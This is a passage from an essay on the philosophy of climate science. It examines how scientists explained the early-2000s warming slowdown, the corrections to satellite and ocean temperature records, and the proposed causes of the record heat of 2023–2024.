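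The Norwegian study is the best evidence that some scientists did accept unwelcome corrections. Outten and colleagues replaced the aerosol data even though the new data added warming, and published a result that left the gap unexplained. CMIP7 also keeps the volcanic correction by including the small eruptions, even though warming has since sped up and modellers no longer need a missing cooling influence as an excuse.

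### Internal variability as an excuse

A modeller can blame internal variability for any miss, because the climate always fluctuates. Unlike an eruption, a fluctuation may not leave particles that a satellite can measure. The explanation is legitimate only if something limits how large the fluctuation can be and when it can occur.

Temperature records help limit how much of the slow warming can be attributed to natural variability. *What do historical temperature records tell us about natural variability* (Brown, 2016) describes estimating the size of natural fluctuations from thermometers and sources such as tree rings instead of from climate models. Lin and Huybers cite an analysis by Brown and colleagues that used estimates of this kind. It found that the slow warming was consistent with projections that assumed moderate emissions, but in the lowest 5 percent of projections for the highest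 emissions. Natural variability could therefore explain why some projections missed, but not easily why all of them did.

Measurements of ocean heat provide another check. If the response to greenhouse gases were weaker than thought, or if modellers had missed a cooling influence, the planet would normally gain heat more slowly. A cool Pacific instead moves heat from the surface to deeper water. In the NorESM runs where the surface warmed more slowly, the ocean below 325 metres tended to take up heat faster. The real ocean also kept gaining heat, though Fyfe and colleagues acknowledge that measurements constrain the flow of heat in the ocean basins poorly.

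A fluctuation should also reverse. If it has hidden some of the warming, temperature should later catch up by rising faster than its long-term rate. A weaker response to greenhouse gases would not produce this faster rise.

### Did the warming resume?

In early 2014 Matthew England and colleagues attributed much of the slow warming to the Pacific trade winds. They wrote that the slowdown could last for much of the decade if the winds kept strengthening, but they expected rapid warming once the winds weakened. In a 2015 forecast that Curry quotes, the UK Met Office said the ten-year trend would rise to around 0.2 °C per decade by 2016 if 2015 and 2016 were both about as warm as the first part of 2015.

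Both years set new records, and fast warming has continued. Foster and Rahmstorf, in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, removed the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun from the temperature record and found with over 98 percent confidence that warming had accelerated. Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says* gives their rates as about 0.2 °C per decade from 1970 to 2015 and 0.34 to 0.42 °C per decade since 2013–14, depending on the dataset.

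The forecasts were useful but not very risky. Even a model that responds weakly to greenhouse gases predicts that warming will resume while those gases keep increasing. The speed of the later warming is better evidence, because warming should be fast during a recovery from a cool fluctuation. It is not conclusive, since falling aerosol pollution could also have sped up the warming.

Foster and Rahmstorf treated fast and slow periods of warming alike. In studying the recent acceleration, they used the same kind of correction they had earlier used to argue that the slowdown was insignificant, according to Maven's Notebook's *In a first, researchers confirm global warming has accelerated in last decade* (2026). Pasini (2026), in *Recent Structural Breaks in Global Temperature Series*, objected that their method could find changes that were not there because it did not properly handle how each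 value depends on earlier ones. Using a test that allows for this dependence, Pasini still found that the warming rate had doubled since about 2013–14.

RealClimate was more cautious because nobody can remove internal variability perfectly, and Foster and Rahmstorf's tests did not include the uncertainty from removing it. Scientists had been cautious about the slowdown for the same reason. The article also showed that observed temperatures remain within the range of the CMIP6 models, but this test is as easy to pass in a decade of fast warming as in one of slow warming.

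Some critics of mainstream climate science also reject the acceleration, as Watts Up With That? does in *No, ScienceDaily, Data Show No 'Sharp Acceleration' in Warming* (2026). Anyone who thinks a decade is too short to establish faster warming should be equally reluctant to judge the models by 15 years of slow warming.

### Which claim was under test?

Jones and Ricketts (2016), in *The climate wars and "the pause"*, apply Lakatos's account of research programmes to the dispute. In their reading, the core theory is that adding greenhouse gases changes the planet's energy balance and warms the climate, while the auxiliary theory describes how the warming appears from one decade to the next. They conclude that critics who said a pause refuted global warming were attacking the core theory with evidence that concerned only the auxiliary theory.

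But Jones and Ricketts also criticise the usual scientific defence that short-term trends are noise and only long-term trends matter. They consider it correct but weak, because there is no objective rule for where the short term ends. They propose that the surface warms largely in steps, as internal variability interacts with the steady forcing. A flat period followed by a jump would then be part of how warming happens.

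Their reading rebuts the claim that greenhouse gases do not warm the climate, but few scientists took that claim seriously. The slow warming raised the more serious question of whether the models responded somewhat too strongly to greenhouse gases. Lakatos's distinction does not settle that question, because the core theory would still hold even if every model warmed 30 percent too fast.

In 2015 Curry, a climate scientist who has often criticised the mainstream view, objected to the argument that the slowdown had never existed, which she called "hiatus revisionism". A group of statisticians and climate scientists had just reported no significant difference between the recent trend and earlier ones. Curry also praised the Norwegian study as a detailed test of one model and called for more such tests, using different forcings and all the available datasets.

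Fyfe and colleagues, a group of prominent climate scientists that included Michael Mann and Benjamin Santer, agreed with part of her objection. They pointed out that studies denying a slowdown had compared recent warming with a period beginning in 1950, which included more than two decades when sulphate had slowed warming. Warming was significantly slower from 2001 to 2014 than from 1972 to 2001. The disagreement was partly about words. A year earlier, Mann (2015), in *Climate Oscillations and the Global Warming Faux Pause*, had denied that there was any pause while accepting that the surface had warmed a bit less than models predicted.

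In 2017 Iselin Medhaug and colleagues reviewed the dispute and traced many of the contradictions to different definitions and datasets. They concluded that changes in forcing, ocean heat uptake, natural variability and incomplete measurements together reconcile the models with the observations. They are probably right, but this shows only that the models' response could have been correct. With so many uncertain corrections, the response could also have been moderately too strong or too weak.

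### Did variability hide warming from 1981 to 2014?

A more recent study argues that the slow years may have led scientists to underestimate the transient climate response. After CMIP6, researchers used past warming to judge which models were realistic. They plotted each model's past warming against its transient climate response, fitted a line and read off the response that corresponded to the observed warming. This method favoured the less sensitive models, but if internal variability had held back the observed warming, the estimated response would be too low.

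In *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026) estimated how much variability had slowed warming. They trained a statistical method on model runs to estimate, from a map of surface temperatures, how far a year's global temperature departs from the average of that model's runs. They then applied it to observed temperature maps and found that variability had lowered the trend from 1981 to 2014 by 0.026 °C per decade, or about 0.09 °C in total. Correcting for this raises the estimated transient climate response by 0.21 °C.

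They also used satellite measurements of sunlight and heat at the top of the atmosphere, which agree better with the more sensitive models. Their combined range for the transient climate response is 1.9 to 2.6 °C, compared with 1.2 to 2.4 °C in the IPCC's 2021 assessment. Gyuleva called it "really bad luck" that earlier studies had used the period when variability had the strongest cooling effect (Aris 2026, *The world is on track to warm 25% more*).

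In *Claim*, a post on Watts Up With That?, Eric Worrall (2026) made the charge of ad hoc reasoning: "When the observations disagree with the model, claim the model is right anyway?" The charge has some merit, because the correction helps models that other scientists had discounted for warming too much. But Gyuleva and colleagues calculated the size of the correction from the pattern of temperatures rather than choosing it to fit those models, and the same method gives a correction of only 0.010 °C per decade for 1981 to 2024. Gyuleva, Knutti and Sippel had also used this approach in *Combination of Internal Variability and Forced Response Reconciles Observed 2023–2024 Warming* (2025), where the observations were surprisingly warm rather than cool.

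A better objection is that the method learned to recognize variability from the models themselves. The eastern Pacific has cooled in recent decades, while models tend to show it warming. Gyuleva and colleagues assume that at least part of this difference is natural fluctuation. Armour, Proistosescu and colleagues, in *Sea-surface temperature pattern effects have slowed global warming*, agree that the pattern of ocean temperatures slowed warming and biased the earlier estimates. But if the models get this pattern wrong because they share a structural error, past warming is a largely invalid guide to their future warming, and removing variability does not fix that problem.

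Even after removing the estimated variability, Gyuleva and colleagues found no model that matched both the warming from 1981 to 2024 and the satellite measurements from 2001 to 2024. When they used 2001 to 2024 for both, one family of models matched both. They concluded that variability was probably not the main cause of the mismatch, and that either the models share an error or the climate's behaviour changed between the two periods.

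## Revising the observations instead of the model

Correcting errors in a temperature record can also close a gap between the record and a model. But blaming the record can protect a model just as blaming an omitted forcing can. The longest such dispute concerned satellite measurements of the lower atmosphere, which for years showed little or no warming where models predicted substantial warming. Researchers found errors in the satellite record, and correcting them removed much of the disagreement, but a gap remains high above the tropics.

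### How satellites measure air temperature

Since late 1978, American weather satellites have carried instruments that measure microwaves from oxygen molecules, which emit more strongly when they are warmer. The most widely used signal comes from a thick layer that reaches from the ground into the stratosphere. Mears and Wentz, in *A New Lower Tropospheric Temperature Dataset Using Microwave Sounding Unit Measurements*, estimate that 10 to 15 percent of this signal comes from the stratosphere. Because the stratosphere has been cooling, its contribution masks some of the warming in the troposphere, the layer beneath it.

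Roy Spencer, then at NASA, and John Christy of the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH) found a way to remove most of it. The instrument scans from side to side, and microwaves that reach it at a slant have passed through more air, so they come from slightly higher up than those from nearly straight below. Subtracting one from the other leaves a temperature for the lower troposphere:

T(lower) = 4 × T(down) − 3 × T(side)

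The formula also magnifies errors. If the sideways reading is wrong by 0.01 °C, the result is wrong by 0.03 °C.

Researchers have to combine readings from many satellites, some of which overlapped only briefly, and correct for changes in each satellite's orbit and instrument. Parker, following the philosopher Eran Tal, describes measurement as an inference from instrument readings that relies on a model of the measuring process. That model is simple and well tested for a mercury thermometer, but for satellites it has many parts, and a small mistake in one of them can cause an error as large as the trend researchers are looking for.

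### Two errors in the UAH record

Spencer and Christy published the first satellite temperature record in 1990 and found no trend from 1979 to 1988, as the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd recounts in a chapter of *Climate Modelling* (Lloyd and Winsberg, 2018). By 1995 their lower-troposphere record showed cooling of 0.05 °C per decade, while surface thermometers showed warming of 0.13 °C per decade.

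In 1998 Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel, of the California company Remote Sensing Systems (RSS), found part of the reason. Thin air at orbital height slows the satellites, which had been sinking by about 1.2 kilometres a year. From a lower orbit, the instrument sees the ground at a slightly different angle, and this made the downward reading rise by 0.008 °C per decade and the sideways reading by 0.052 °C. The formula turned these two false warmings into a false cooling:

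4 × 0.008 − 3 × 0.052 ≈ −0.12 °C per decade

Wentz and Schabel looked for an error because the satellite trends seemed physically implausible, but they calculated its size from tracking data and geometry, without using surface temperatures. The false cooling also appeared mainly in the years when the satellites sank fastest, 1979–83 and 1989–92, as an active sun heated and expanded the upper atmosphere.

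Christy agreed that the effect was real, according to Down To Earth's *Skeptics lose their main foothold in the global warming debate*. But he had also found three other factors that offset it, leaving a cooling of 0.01 °C per decade. The next error turned out to be in another adjustment to the UAH record, for the time of day.

A satellite that first passes over a place in the early afternoon may, some years later, pass over it in the evening, when the air is cooler. Without a correction, this drift looks like a cooling climate. Spencer and Christy estimated the daily temperature cycle by comparing views to the left and right of the satellite's path, where the local time differs. Mears and Wentz showed in 2005 that this calculation could get the sign wrong. If the air warmed steadily by 1 °C an hour, the left-hand views should give a temperature about 0.33 °C lower, because they cover places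 where it is about 20 minutes earlier. Spencer and Christy's UAH formula gave one 0.61 °C higher, because it subtracts the outermost views, where it is earlier still.

Climate Audit's *Satellite Measurements* (2005) reproduces the note in which the UAH team credited Mears and Wentz with finding the error. Spencer and Christy corrected it within months and acknowledged it in a letter to *Science*, as RealClimate's *More satellite stuff* (2005) reports. The two corrections changed the trends as follows, in °C per decade:

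| Correction | Period | Global trend before | Global trend after | Tropical trend before | Tropical trend after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinking orbits | 1979–1995 | −0.05 | +0.07 | −0.11 | +0.01 |
| Drifting observation times | 1979–2003 | +0.087 | +0.125 | −0.015 | +0.051 |

Mears and Wentz's own record warmed faster still, by 0.192 °C per decade globally and 0.153 °C in the tropics. They took the daily temperature cycle from a climate model, a possible weakness because using a model to correct data that will test models seems circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* holds that relying on the theory under test is a serious problem only if it guarantees a favourable result. A model's daily cycle does not determine how fast its climate warms over decades, so using it did not guarantee such a result, though the cycle could still have been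 wrong.

Stephen Po-Chedley, Tyler Thorsen and Qiang Fu checked this in 2015 by estimating the daily cycle from the satellite data themselves. The model-based correction and theirs gave trends for the tropical middle troposphere that differed by less than 0.02 °C per decade. Their trend for 1979 to 2012 was 0.114 °C per decade, compared with 0.029 °C in the UAH record, according to Skeptical Science.

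### Whether weather balloons could settle it

Christy and Spencer defended their record by pointing out that it agreed with data from weather balloons, which carry thermometers through the air. Lloyd calls this attitude direct empiricism, because it treats some data as a plain view of reality and judges everything else against them. She contrasts it with complex empiricism, the view that all data depend on assumptions, so researchers must test observations, theory and models against one another.

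The balloon records had serious faults of their own. Weather services had launched the balloons for local forecasts, often changed the instruments, and had few stations over the oceans. Trends at single stations could vary by 0.1 °C per decade. In 1999 Benjamin Santer and colleagues found that different assumptions about how well the stations represented the globe could change a warming trend into a cooling one. Sunlight also heated the sensors. As this error shrank over the years, the air seemed to cool.

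The balloon data were also not fully independent of the satellite record. Lloyd points out that Christy and Spencer had used balloon data to help choose how to join the data from different satellites, then cited the agreement between the two records as confirmation. After they corrected the 2005 error, RealClimate concluded that the earlier match had been a coincidence.

Lloyd's distinction explains why each side thought the other was ignoring the evidence, but it is a little unfair to the UAH team. Christy (2003) lists five revisions of the record, so he and Spencer knew that satellite data need interpretation, though they were less critical of the balloon data. Lloyd says less about a danger of complex empiricism. If all data depend on assumptions, a modeller can dismiss any awkward measurement by doubting one of them.

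The dispute progressed once other groups could examine the satellite data. In 2000 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, with Christy, Spencer and Wentz among its members, recommended releasing the raw readings so that other groups could process them. Three groups later obtained trends of 0.04, 0.13 and 0.22 °C per decade for the middle troposphere from the same raw data. The range was embarrassing, but researchers now had specific differences to trace.

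### A fault, a check and both directions

In April 1912 the physicist Robert Millikan was measuring the charge of the electron using oil drops. He wrote "Publish" beside the data for one drop, calculated the charge, found that it differed from his other results, and then wrote "Won't work". He never published the result or explained why he had left it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which describes the case, says that scientists who exclude data need a reason other than that the data didn't match their expectations.

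The reason for revising a climate record should include an identified physical fault, such as a satellite's sinking orbit. A check that doesn't rely on the model the revision helps should confirm the fault or its size. Researchers should also apply the correction whichever way it moves the result, to guard against the biased search described in the previous section.

The orbital correction easily meets the first two conditions. The correction for observation times does too, since anyone could verify the mistake in the formula. Mears and Wentz also noted that water vapour over the tropical oceans had increased by more than 2 percent per decade since 1988, which would be hard to explain if the air above had not warmed.

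Later revisions have moved satellite records both toward and away from the models. In 2012 Po-Chedley and Fu reported a calibration error that had made the UAH record warm too slowly, and correcting it brought the record closer to the others and to the models, according to R&D World. Christy and Spencer disputed the finding. In 2018 they and their colleagues argued that one satellite, NOAA-14, had introduced false warming into the other groups' records. In 2023 a group at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) published a new version of its own record, rebuilt by working backwards from recent satellites with stable orbits. The new version warmed more slowly than the old one, which moved it away from the models.

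### Ships, buoys and the Arctic

Critics made a similar charge about revisions to surface temperatures during the slow warming after 1998. In 2015 Thomas Karl and colleagues at NOAA published a new analysis that raised the estimated warming trend for 1998 to 2012 from 0.039 to 0.086 °C per decade. Critics accused them of altering data to erase an awkward result, and the chairman of the science committee in the US House of Representatives subpoenaed their emails.

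The main corrections were to sea temperatures. Ships usually measure water drawn in to cool the engines, which has warmed slightly by the time it is measured, so their readings average about 0.12 °C higher than those of nearby drifting buoys. Suppose, for illustration, that the ocean's temperature stayed constant while the buoys' share of the readings rose from 10 to 90 percent. The average would fall by 0.8 × 0.12, or about 0.10 °C. Karl and colleagues added 0.12 °C to the buoy readings. Some critics objected that this adjusted the better instruments to match the worse ones, but subtracting 0.12 °C from the ship readings would have given the same trend. A larger part of the change came from continuing to correct the ship readings, using nighttime air temperatures measured at sea.

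In 2017 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues tested the new record against instruments that did not need these corrections. They built one sea temperature record from buoys alone, one from satellites that measure infrared light from the sea surface, and one from Argo floats, which drift underwater and rise to transmit their data. All three agreed better with NOAA's new record than with its old one. The satellite and float records were independent tests because NOAA's new record used none of their data, though it did use data from the buoys.

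NOAA's corrections also meet the condition about direction. Before the Second World War, sailors often measured sea temperature by hauling a bucket of water on deck, where the water cooled by evaporation. Correcting for this raises the early temperatures, so the corrections reduce the estimated global warming over the whole period since the late nineteenth century.

Kevin Cowtan and Robert Way (2014) dealt with missing measurements instead of faulty ones. A widely used British record covered only about 84 percent of the globe, with gaps mostly at the poles and in Africa. Leaving these regions out amounts to assuming that they warmed at the average rate, but the Arctic was warming much faster. Cowtan and Way filled the gaps by statistical interpolation and, in a second version, with help from the UAH satellite record, which was not known for exaggerating the warming. The second version raised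 the trend since 1997 to two and a half times its previous value. They also tested their method by hiding some measurements and checking how well it predicted them. It did better than leaving the gaps empty.

Parker describes a different kind of check on land temperatures, a reconstruction that used air pressure and sea temperatures but no land thermometers. It still found warming over land similar to what the thermometers show. Badly placed thermometers or bias in how scientists adjusted the readings could not have produced that agreement.

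### The gap above the tropics

When the tropical surface warms, the air several kilometres above it should warm more, because warmer surface air carries more water vapour, which releases heat as it rises and condenses. Santer, Wigley and colleagues (2005), in *Amplification of Surface Temperature Trends and Variability in the Tropical Atmosphere*, compared this effect in observations and in 49 runs of 19 models. In both, temperatures in the lower troposphere varied from month to month about 1.3 times as much as those at the surface. Over two decades, the models still showed this amplification, but the RSS satellite record was the only observational record that did.

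Santer and colleagues considered two explanations. Different physics might control the long-term trend, in which case the models were wrong, or the data might contain errors. They thought errors more plausible, because a small mistake in joining the records of two satellites can distort a trend over decades while hardly affecting monthly changes. This was a good reason to suspect the data, but it did not identify a specific error. Mears and Wentz found one in the same year.

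Correcting that fault did not close the gap in the UAH record. Christy (2007) gives a tropical trend of 0.05 ± 0.07 °C per decade after the correction, while the surface warmed by 0.13 °C per decade. Multiplying the surface trend by 1.3 gives an expected trend of 0.17 °C per decade, close to the RSS figure but well above UAH's.

Also in 2007, David Douglass, Christy and two colleagues compared 22 models with balloon and satellite trends and reported that the models disagreed with the observations. But their test used the uncertainty of the models' average, which is much smaller than the fluctuation in a single run or in the real climate. If σ is the spread of the runs, the test allowed the observations to differ from the average by about 2σ/√21, or 0.44σ. Even if the models were perfect and differed only by chance, the real climate would fail this test about two times in three.

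Santer and 16 colleagues pointed out the mistake in 2008. They repeated the comparison with newer data, included the uncertainty of the observed trends, and found no serious inconsistency. But their comparison ended in 1999. When Ross McKitrick and colleagues extended it to 2009, the models showed significantly faster warming than the observations. In *Tropospheric temperature trends* (2011), Thorne, Lanzante and colleagues reviewed the whole dispute and still found no fundamental disagreement between models and data, given the uncertainties in both. That conclusion was defensible, but it depended heavily on the uncertainties being large.

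Claims about the size of the gap have varied too. Christy said the bulk of the atmosphere was warming at only a quarter to a half of the rate in models. Skeptical Science cites a 2011 study by Santer and colleagues in which the models' average lower-troposphere trend averaged 1.55 times the UAH trend and never exceeded 1.73 times the observed trend.

### A test of the models' core?

In 2018 McKitrick and Christy tried to use the tropical gap to directly test what they called the models' major hypothesis, the combination of structure and settings that determines climate sensitivity. They argued that a fair test needs a measurable quantity that models predict clearly, that modellers have not tuned to, and that no other influence would change in the same way. They chose the temperature of the tropical air roughly 9 to 12 kilometres up. From 1958 to 2017 the models showed average warming there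 of 0.33 °C per decade, while the balloon records showed 0.17 °C. All 102 model runs showed faster warming than the observations, most of them significantly faster.

This argument is more careful than most in the dispute, and its condition about tuning is a strength, but its last condition is weak. The temperature of the air aloft follows that of the sea surface below it, whatever warmed the sea. If the models' tropical oceans warm too quickly, the air above them will too, even if the models' overall response to greenhouse gases is right. The missed prediction therefore counts against a combination of claims, as Duhem would have expected, and the claim about climate sensitivity is only one of them.

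Po-Chedley and colleagues examined this possibility in 2021. Between 1979 and 2018, the average CMIP6 model warmed the tropical middle troposphere about twice as fast as satellites observed, but 13 percent of the runs fell within the observed range. In those runs, as in reality, the central and eastern Pacific warmed little. The runs came from models with both low and high climate sensitivity, so slow warming aloft does not by itself indicate low sensitivity. But the objection to Gyuleva and colleagues' method applies here too, because the mismatch between the real Pacific pattern and the simulated ones may come from an error that the models share.

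Santer and colleagues took another approach in the same year. In models, tropical air temperature and water vapour increase together in a nearly fixed ratio, but the satellite records did not match it. The team concluded that if the models have the ratio right, the satellites either understate the warming or overstate the increase in vapour. That is a reason to look for another fault in the data, but correcting the record on this basis would be premature because the check relies on the models.

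Revised temperature records have not removed the gap between modeled and observed warming. RSS released a version of its record that showed faster warming, but Spencer (2017), in *Warming in the Tropics?*, showed that even this version warmed less than the models in the tropics. In 2023, NOAA released a revision that showed slower warming, which widened the gap again.

In a report published by the US Department of Energy in July 2025, Christy, Curry, McKitrick, Spencer and the physicist Steven Koonin wrote that climate models generally run "hot", with too much warming at the surface and too much amplification in the troposphere. More than 85 scientists replied, in a review organised by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, that the report cited research selectively and misrepresented it. Hausfather objected that the report had used only a supplementary figure from his evaluation of old projections,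 showing overestimated carbon dioxide, and had left out the main finding that most of the projections had performed well.

The report was right that the average model warms the tropical troposphere too much, and its critics had published much of the evidence. Many also accept that some CMIP6 models are too sensitive. Parker notes that the IPCC had already given such models less weight in its 2021 projections of global temperature. The excess warming in the raw average therefore does not carry over directly into those projections. Showing that the remaining models also respond too strongly would require evidence that separates their sensitivity from the pattern of warming in the Pacific.

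## The record heat of 2023 and 2024

Most of the missed predictions described so far overestimated warming, but forecasts for 2023 underestimated it. Global temperature set monthly records for 15 months in a row, from June 2023 to August 2024, according to NASA, and the heat of late 2023 far exceeded the forecasts. Scientists soon proposed half a dozen causes. They estimated the size of most of these causes' effects and made predictions about later years for some, so later evidence can test the explanations.

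### The size of the surprise

In March 2024 Gavin Schmidt wrote in *Nature* that 2023 had been about 0.2 °C warmer than expected and that no known influence could explain the difference. He called this "an unprecedented knowledge gap" (Axios, *Scientist*, 2024).

Schmidt derived the expectation from the long-term trend and the state of ENSO at the start of the year, using simple statistics rather than a climate model. Other methods also missed, as Schmidt (2024) recounts in *New journal: Nature 2023?*, a running list of research on the subject. Tippett and Becker found that forecasts starting from the observed state of the climate had all underestimated the warmth of 2023. Rantanen and Laaksonen found that the September record was well outside the range of the CMIP6 ensemble.

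The timing was also odd. The greatest heat of 2023 came between August and November, before El Niño peaked, whereas in earlier El Niños it came in the February, March and April after the peak. Schmidt said this had never happened in the temperature record and did not happen in climate models (ArcaMax, *'Humbling, and a bit worrying'*).

In the Science Museum Group's *Are we entering a new uncharted climate era*, Schmidt says the causes proposed so far explained only a few hundredths of a degree. He was struck by "how confident the people are that they know the answer". His reaction is close to Scott's complaint about ad hoc reasoning, because nobody yet had grounds for accepting any one of these causes as the explanation.

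### The candidates

In January 2020 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, sharply cut the sulphur allowed in ship fuel. Ships were soon emitting about 7 million tonnes less sulphur dioxide a year. With fewer sulphate particles, clouds over the shipping routes reflect less sunlight.

In July 2023, before the most surprising heat, Carbon Brief estimated that the effect was a forcing of 0.08 watts per square metre and about 0.04 °C of warming in 2023. The best-known later estimate, by Yuan and colleagues in 2024, was 0.2 ± 0.11 watts per square metre over the ocean, or about 0.14 over the whole globe. Other groups published global figures from 0.06 to 0.2. Most estimates made after the record heat are higher than Carbon Brief's. This is a reason for some caution, although the later estimates come from several different models.

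Yuan and colleagues also calculated that the new rules would cause about 0.16 °C of warming, on a timescale of seven years. A commenter on Schmidt's article objected that so small a forcing should produce only about 0.06 °C. The formula for transient warming agrees:

1.8 × 0.14 / 3.93 ≈ 0.06 °C

Even after the climate had fully adjusted, a global forcing of 0.14 W/m² would produce 0.16 °C of warming only if the climate sensitivity were about 4.5 °C.

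Another candidate was the January 2022 eruption of the undersea volcano Hunga Tonga–Hunga Ha'apai. It increased the water vapour in the stratosphere by about 10 percent. Since water vapour is a greenhouse gas, the eruption might have warmed the climate, which would be unusual for a volcano. In one modelling study, the added vapour caused about 0.03 °C of warming. But the volcano also released sulphur dioxide, which formed reflective particles. Schoeberl and colleagues estimated that the particles had the stronger effect, with a net forcing of −0.17 ± 0.07 watts per square metre over 2022 and 2023.

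The sun contributed as well. Its output rises and falls in a cycle of about 11 years, and the current cycle began earlier and grew stronger than expected. In 2023 the sunlight reaching Earth was 0.97 watts per square metre above the average of the previous 20 years. Averaging this over Earth's spherical surface divides it by 4, and Earth reflects about 30 percent of it, so the forcing was about 0.17 watts per square metre (0.97 / 4 × 0.7). The CMIP6 models shared a forecast of the sun's output that was too low for 2023. This input error left out about 0.1 watts per square metre of forcing and accounts for part of their miss.

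East Asia's sulphur dioxide emissions fell from 38 million tonnes in 2006 to 11 million in 2022. This cut was much larger than the one in shipping, but it was gradual, so most of its effect was already part of the warming trend before 2023. It helps explain why the world has been warming quickly, but not why one year was so far above the trend.

El Niño was the obvious explanation, but it developed only during 2023, after three years of La Niña. Raghuraman and colleagues examined model runs with no changes in forcing and argued that El Niño could produce a jump like the one in 2023. Some such runs suggest that a switch from a three-year La Niña to El Niño can raise global temperature by up to 0.25 °C. Schmidt objected that Raghuraman and colleagues had not shown that anyone could have predicted the 2023 jump from this relationship.

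### Adding up the estimates

In March 2025 Schmidt and Hausfather, in *Global mean surface temperature anomalies in 2023/2024*, combined the estimates for the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather agency. They fitted a smooth trend to global temperature up to 2022, extended it by two years, and tried to explain how far 2023 and 2024 lay above it. For El Niño they used its average past effect on global temperature. The WMO report gives these figures for 2023:

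| Candidate | Forcing (W/m²) | Effect on 2023 (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| El Niño | None (internal variability) | +0.01 |
| Cleaner ship fuel | +0.15 | +0.03 to +0.08 |
| Stronger sun | +0.17 | +0.04 |
| East Asian clean-up | +0.14 since 2006 | +0.01 since 2020 |
| Hunga Tonga | −0.15 | −0.02 |
| Combined | | +0.09 ± 0.13 |
| Observed excess | | +0.18 |

For 2024, the combined estimate was 0.23 ± 0.14 °C and the observed excess was 0.26 °C. The match was better mainly because El Niño added 0.13 °C that year. In *WMO: Update on 2023/4 Anomalies* (2025), Schmidt says that shipping accounts for only a fraction of the excess in either year, and that the sun contributed a comparable amount.

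The known causes therefore explain about half of the excess in 2023. The observed excess is still within the uncertainty range for their combined effect, but this is not a very demanding test, because the range runs from −0.04 to 0.22 °C and a year exactly on the trend would also have passed. Most of the uncertainty comes from El Niño.

Schmidt had proposed his own test in 2024. Earlier El Niños suggested that the anomaly should diminish by August, and he said that if it did not, the world would be in "uncharted territory". August 2024 still set a record, though summer temperatures only narrowly exceeded those of 2023. The result is hard to interpret because, by the later estimate, an ordinary El Niño effect accounts for half of the 2024 excess.

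### A candidate with the unhelpful sign

Schmidt and Hausfather counted the Hunga Tonga eruption as 0.02 °C of cooling, which widened the gap in 2023. If they had wanted to narrow it, they could have used the estimate of 0.03 °C of warming from water vapour instead. That would have raised the explained warming from 0.09 to 0.14 °C, most of the observed excess.

Researchers would almost never include a cooling influence if they were choosing sizes to close the gap between prediction and observation, but they might well include one if they were estimating each size separately. Including one is therefore evidence that they did not choose the sizes to fit. Schmidt's surprise that the East Asian effect was negligible is further evidence of this.

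This evidence is limited, however, because cleaner air and a brighter sun could only have warmed the planet. Of the candidates in the table, only Hunga Tonga and El Niño could easily have had either sign. The sign is also little help in judging how the candidates were chosen. People were looking for extra heat, so they may have overlooked cooling influences, just as an uneven search could have biased the explanations for the slow warming after 1998.

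### Less reflected sunlight

Helge Goessling and two colleagues started from satellite measurements of the sunlight Earth reflects. Reflectivity was at a record low in 2023, largely because there were fewer low clouds. They estimated that this had added about 0.22 °C to that year's temperature, El Niño about 0.07 °C and the sun about 0.03 °C. In *Nature 2023: Part II* (2024), Schmidt called their study perhaps the most interesting so far, because others had linked reflectivity to the heat only vaguely.

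Adding the 0.22 °C to the causes in the WMO table would count the same heat twice, because cleaner ship fuel warms the planet by making it less reflective. Goessling's method also cannot separate the effect of fewer particles, which is a forcing, from the effect of clouds thinning as the planet warms, which is part of the climate's response. The satellite data therefore show how the extra heat entered the climate but not whether the models had the wrong inputs or the wrong response, which is another instance of Duhem's problem.

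George Tselioudis and colleagues found that the dry belts on either side of the tropics had widened and that storm tracks had moved towards the poles, which changed where clouds form. In a preprint, they estimated that these shifts account for about 80 percent of the satellite trend in absorbed sunlight. If that is right, cleaner air can directly explain only a small part of the trend.

### Three readings and what they predict

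Terhaar and colleagues interpret the record heat as a rare fluctuation on top of steady warming. They searched climate models for jumps in sea surface temperature and found that a new record should exceed the old one by 0.25 °C or more only about once in 512 years. If they are right, the models need no revision, and temperatures should return to the earlier trend.

An event with odds of 1 in 512 in any given year has about an 8 percent chance of happening at least once in 45 years, which makes it an unlikely but plausible explanation. This estimate assumes that the models have the right amount of internal variability. Rantanen and Laaksonen looked only at September 2023 and concluded that internal variability alone was extremely unlikely to have caused that month's jump in temperature.

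James Hansen's group thinks scientists have underestimated both the cooling effect of aerosols and climate sensitivity. In 2023 it estimated the sensitivity at around 4.8 °C and warned that warming could exceed 1.5 °C by the end of the decade and 2 °C by 2050 (Scientific American, *Earth Reacts to Greenhouse Gases More Strongly Than We Thought*). If the group is right, cleaner air has reduced the aerosol cooling that had offset some of the warming, and the heat should persist and grow.

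Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year*, explain how estimates of climate sensitivity depend on past aerosol cooling. If that cooling stayed nearly constant from 1970 to 2005, as in the IPCC's best estimate, a sensitivity near 3 °C matches the observed warming. If it grew by 0.5 watts per square metre over those years, the match requires a sensitivity of 4.5 °C, and if it grew by 1 watt, 6 °C. Hansen and colleagues prefer the 4.5 °C case, partly because it best reproduces temperatures since 1880.

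The same trade-off made the sulphate results of the 1990s hard to judge. Hansen and colleagues write that "the unmeasured aerosol forcing has always provided the flexibility needed" for models to match past warming. That also applies to their own middle case, which they chose partly by using the temperature record. Their better evidence comes from the last ice age, which they argue was about 7 °C colder than the present climate. That difference would imply a sensitivity of 4 to 5 °C without using any recent temperatures.

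Their estimate for shipping is also much larger than others', at least a few tenths of a watt per square metre. They also cite the loss of reflectivity as evidence for a strong cloud feedback, arguing that the loss of aerosols can explain only a small part of it. But a larger shipping effect weakens this evidence, because it leaves less of the lost reflectivity for the feedback to explain.

Foster and Rahmstorf's claim that warming has accelerated describes the trend, not its cause. If the claim is right, temperatures in later years should stay near a steeper trend line once researchers allow for El Niño. Hansen's account predicts this, but so does an account that combines a more moderate effect of falling pollution with ordinary climate sensitivity.

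### Has warming accelerated?

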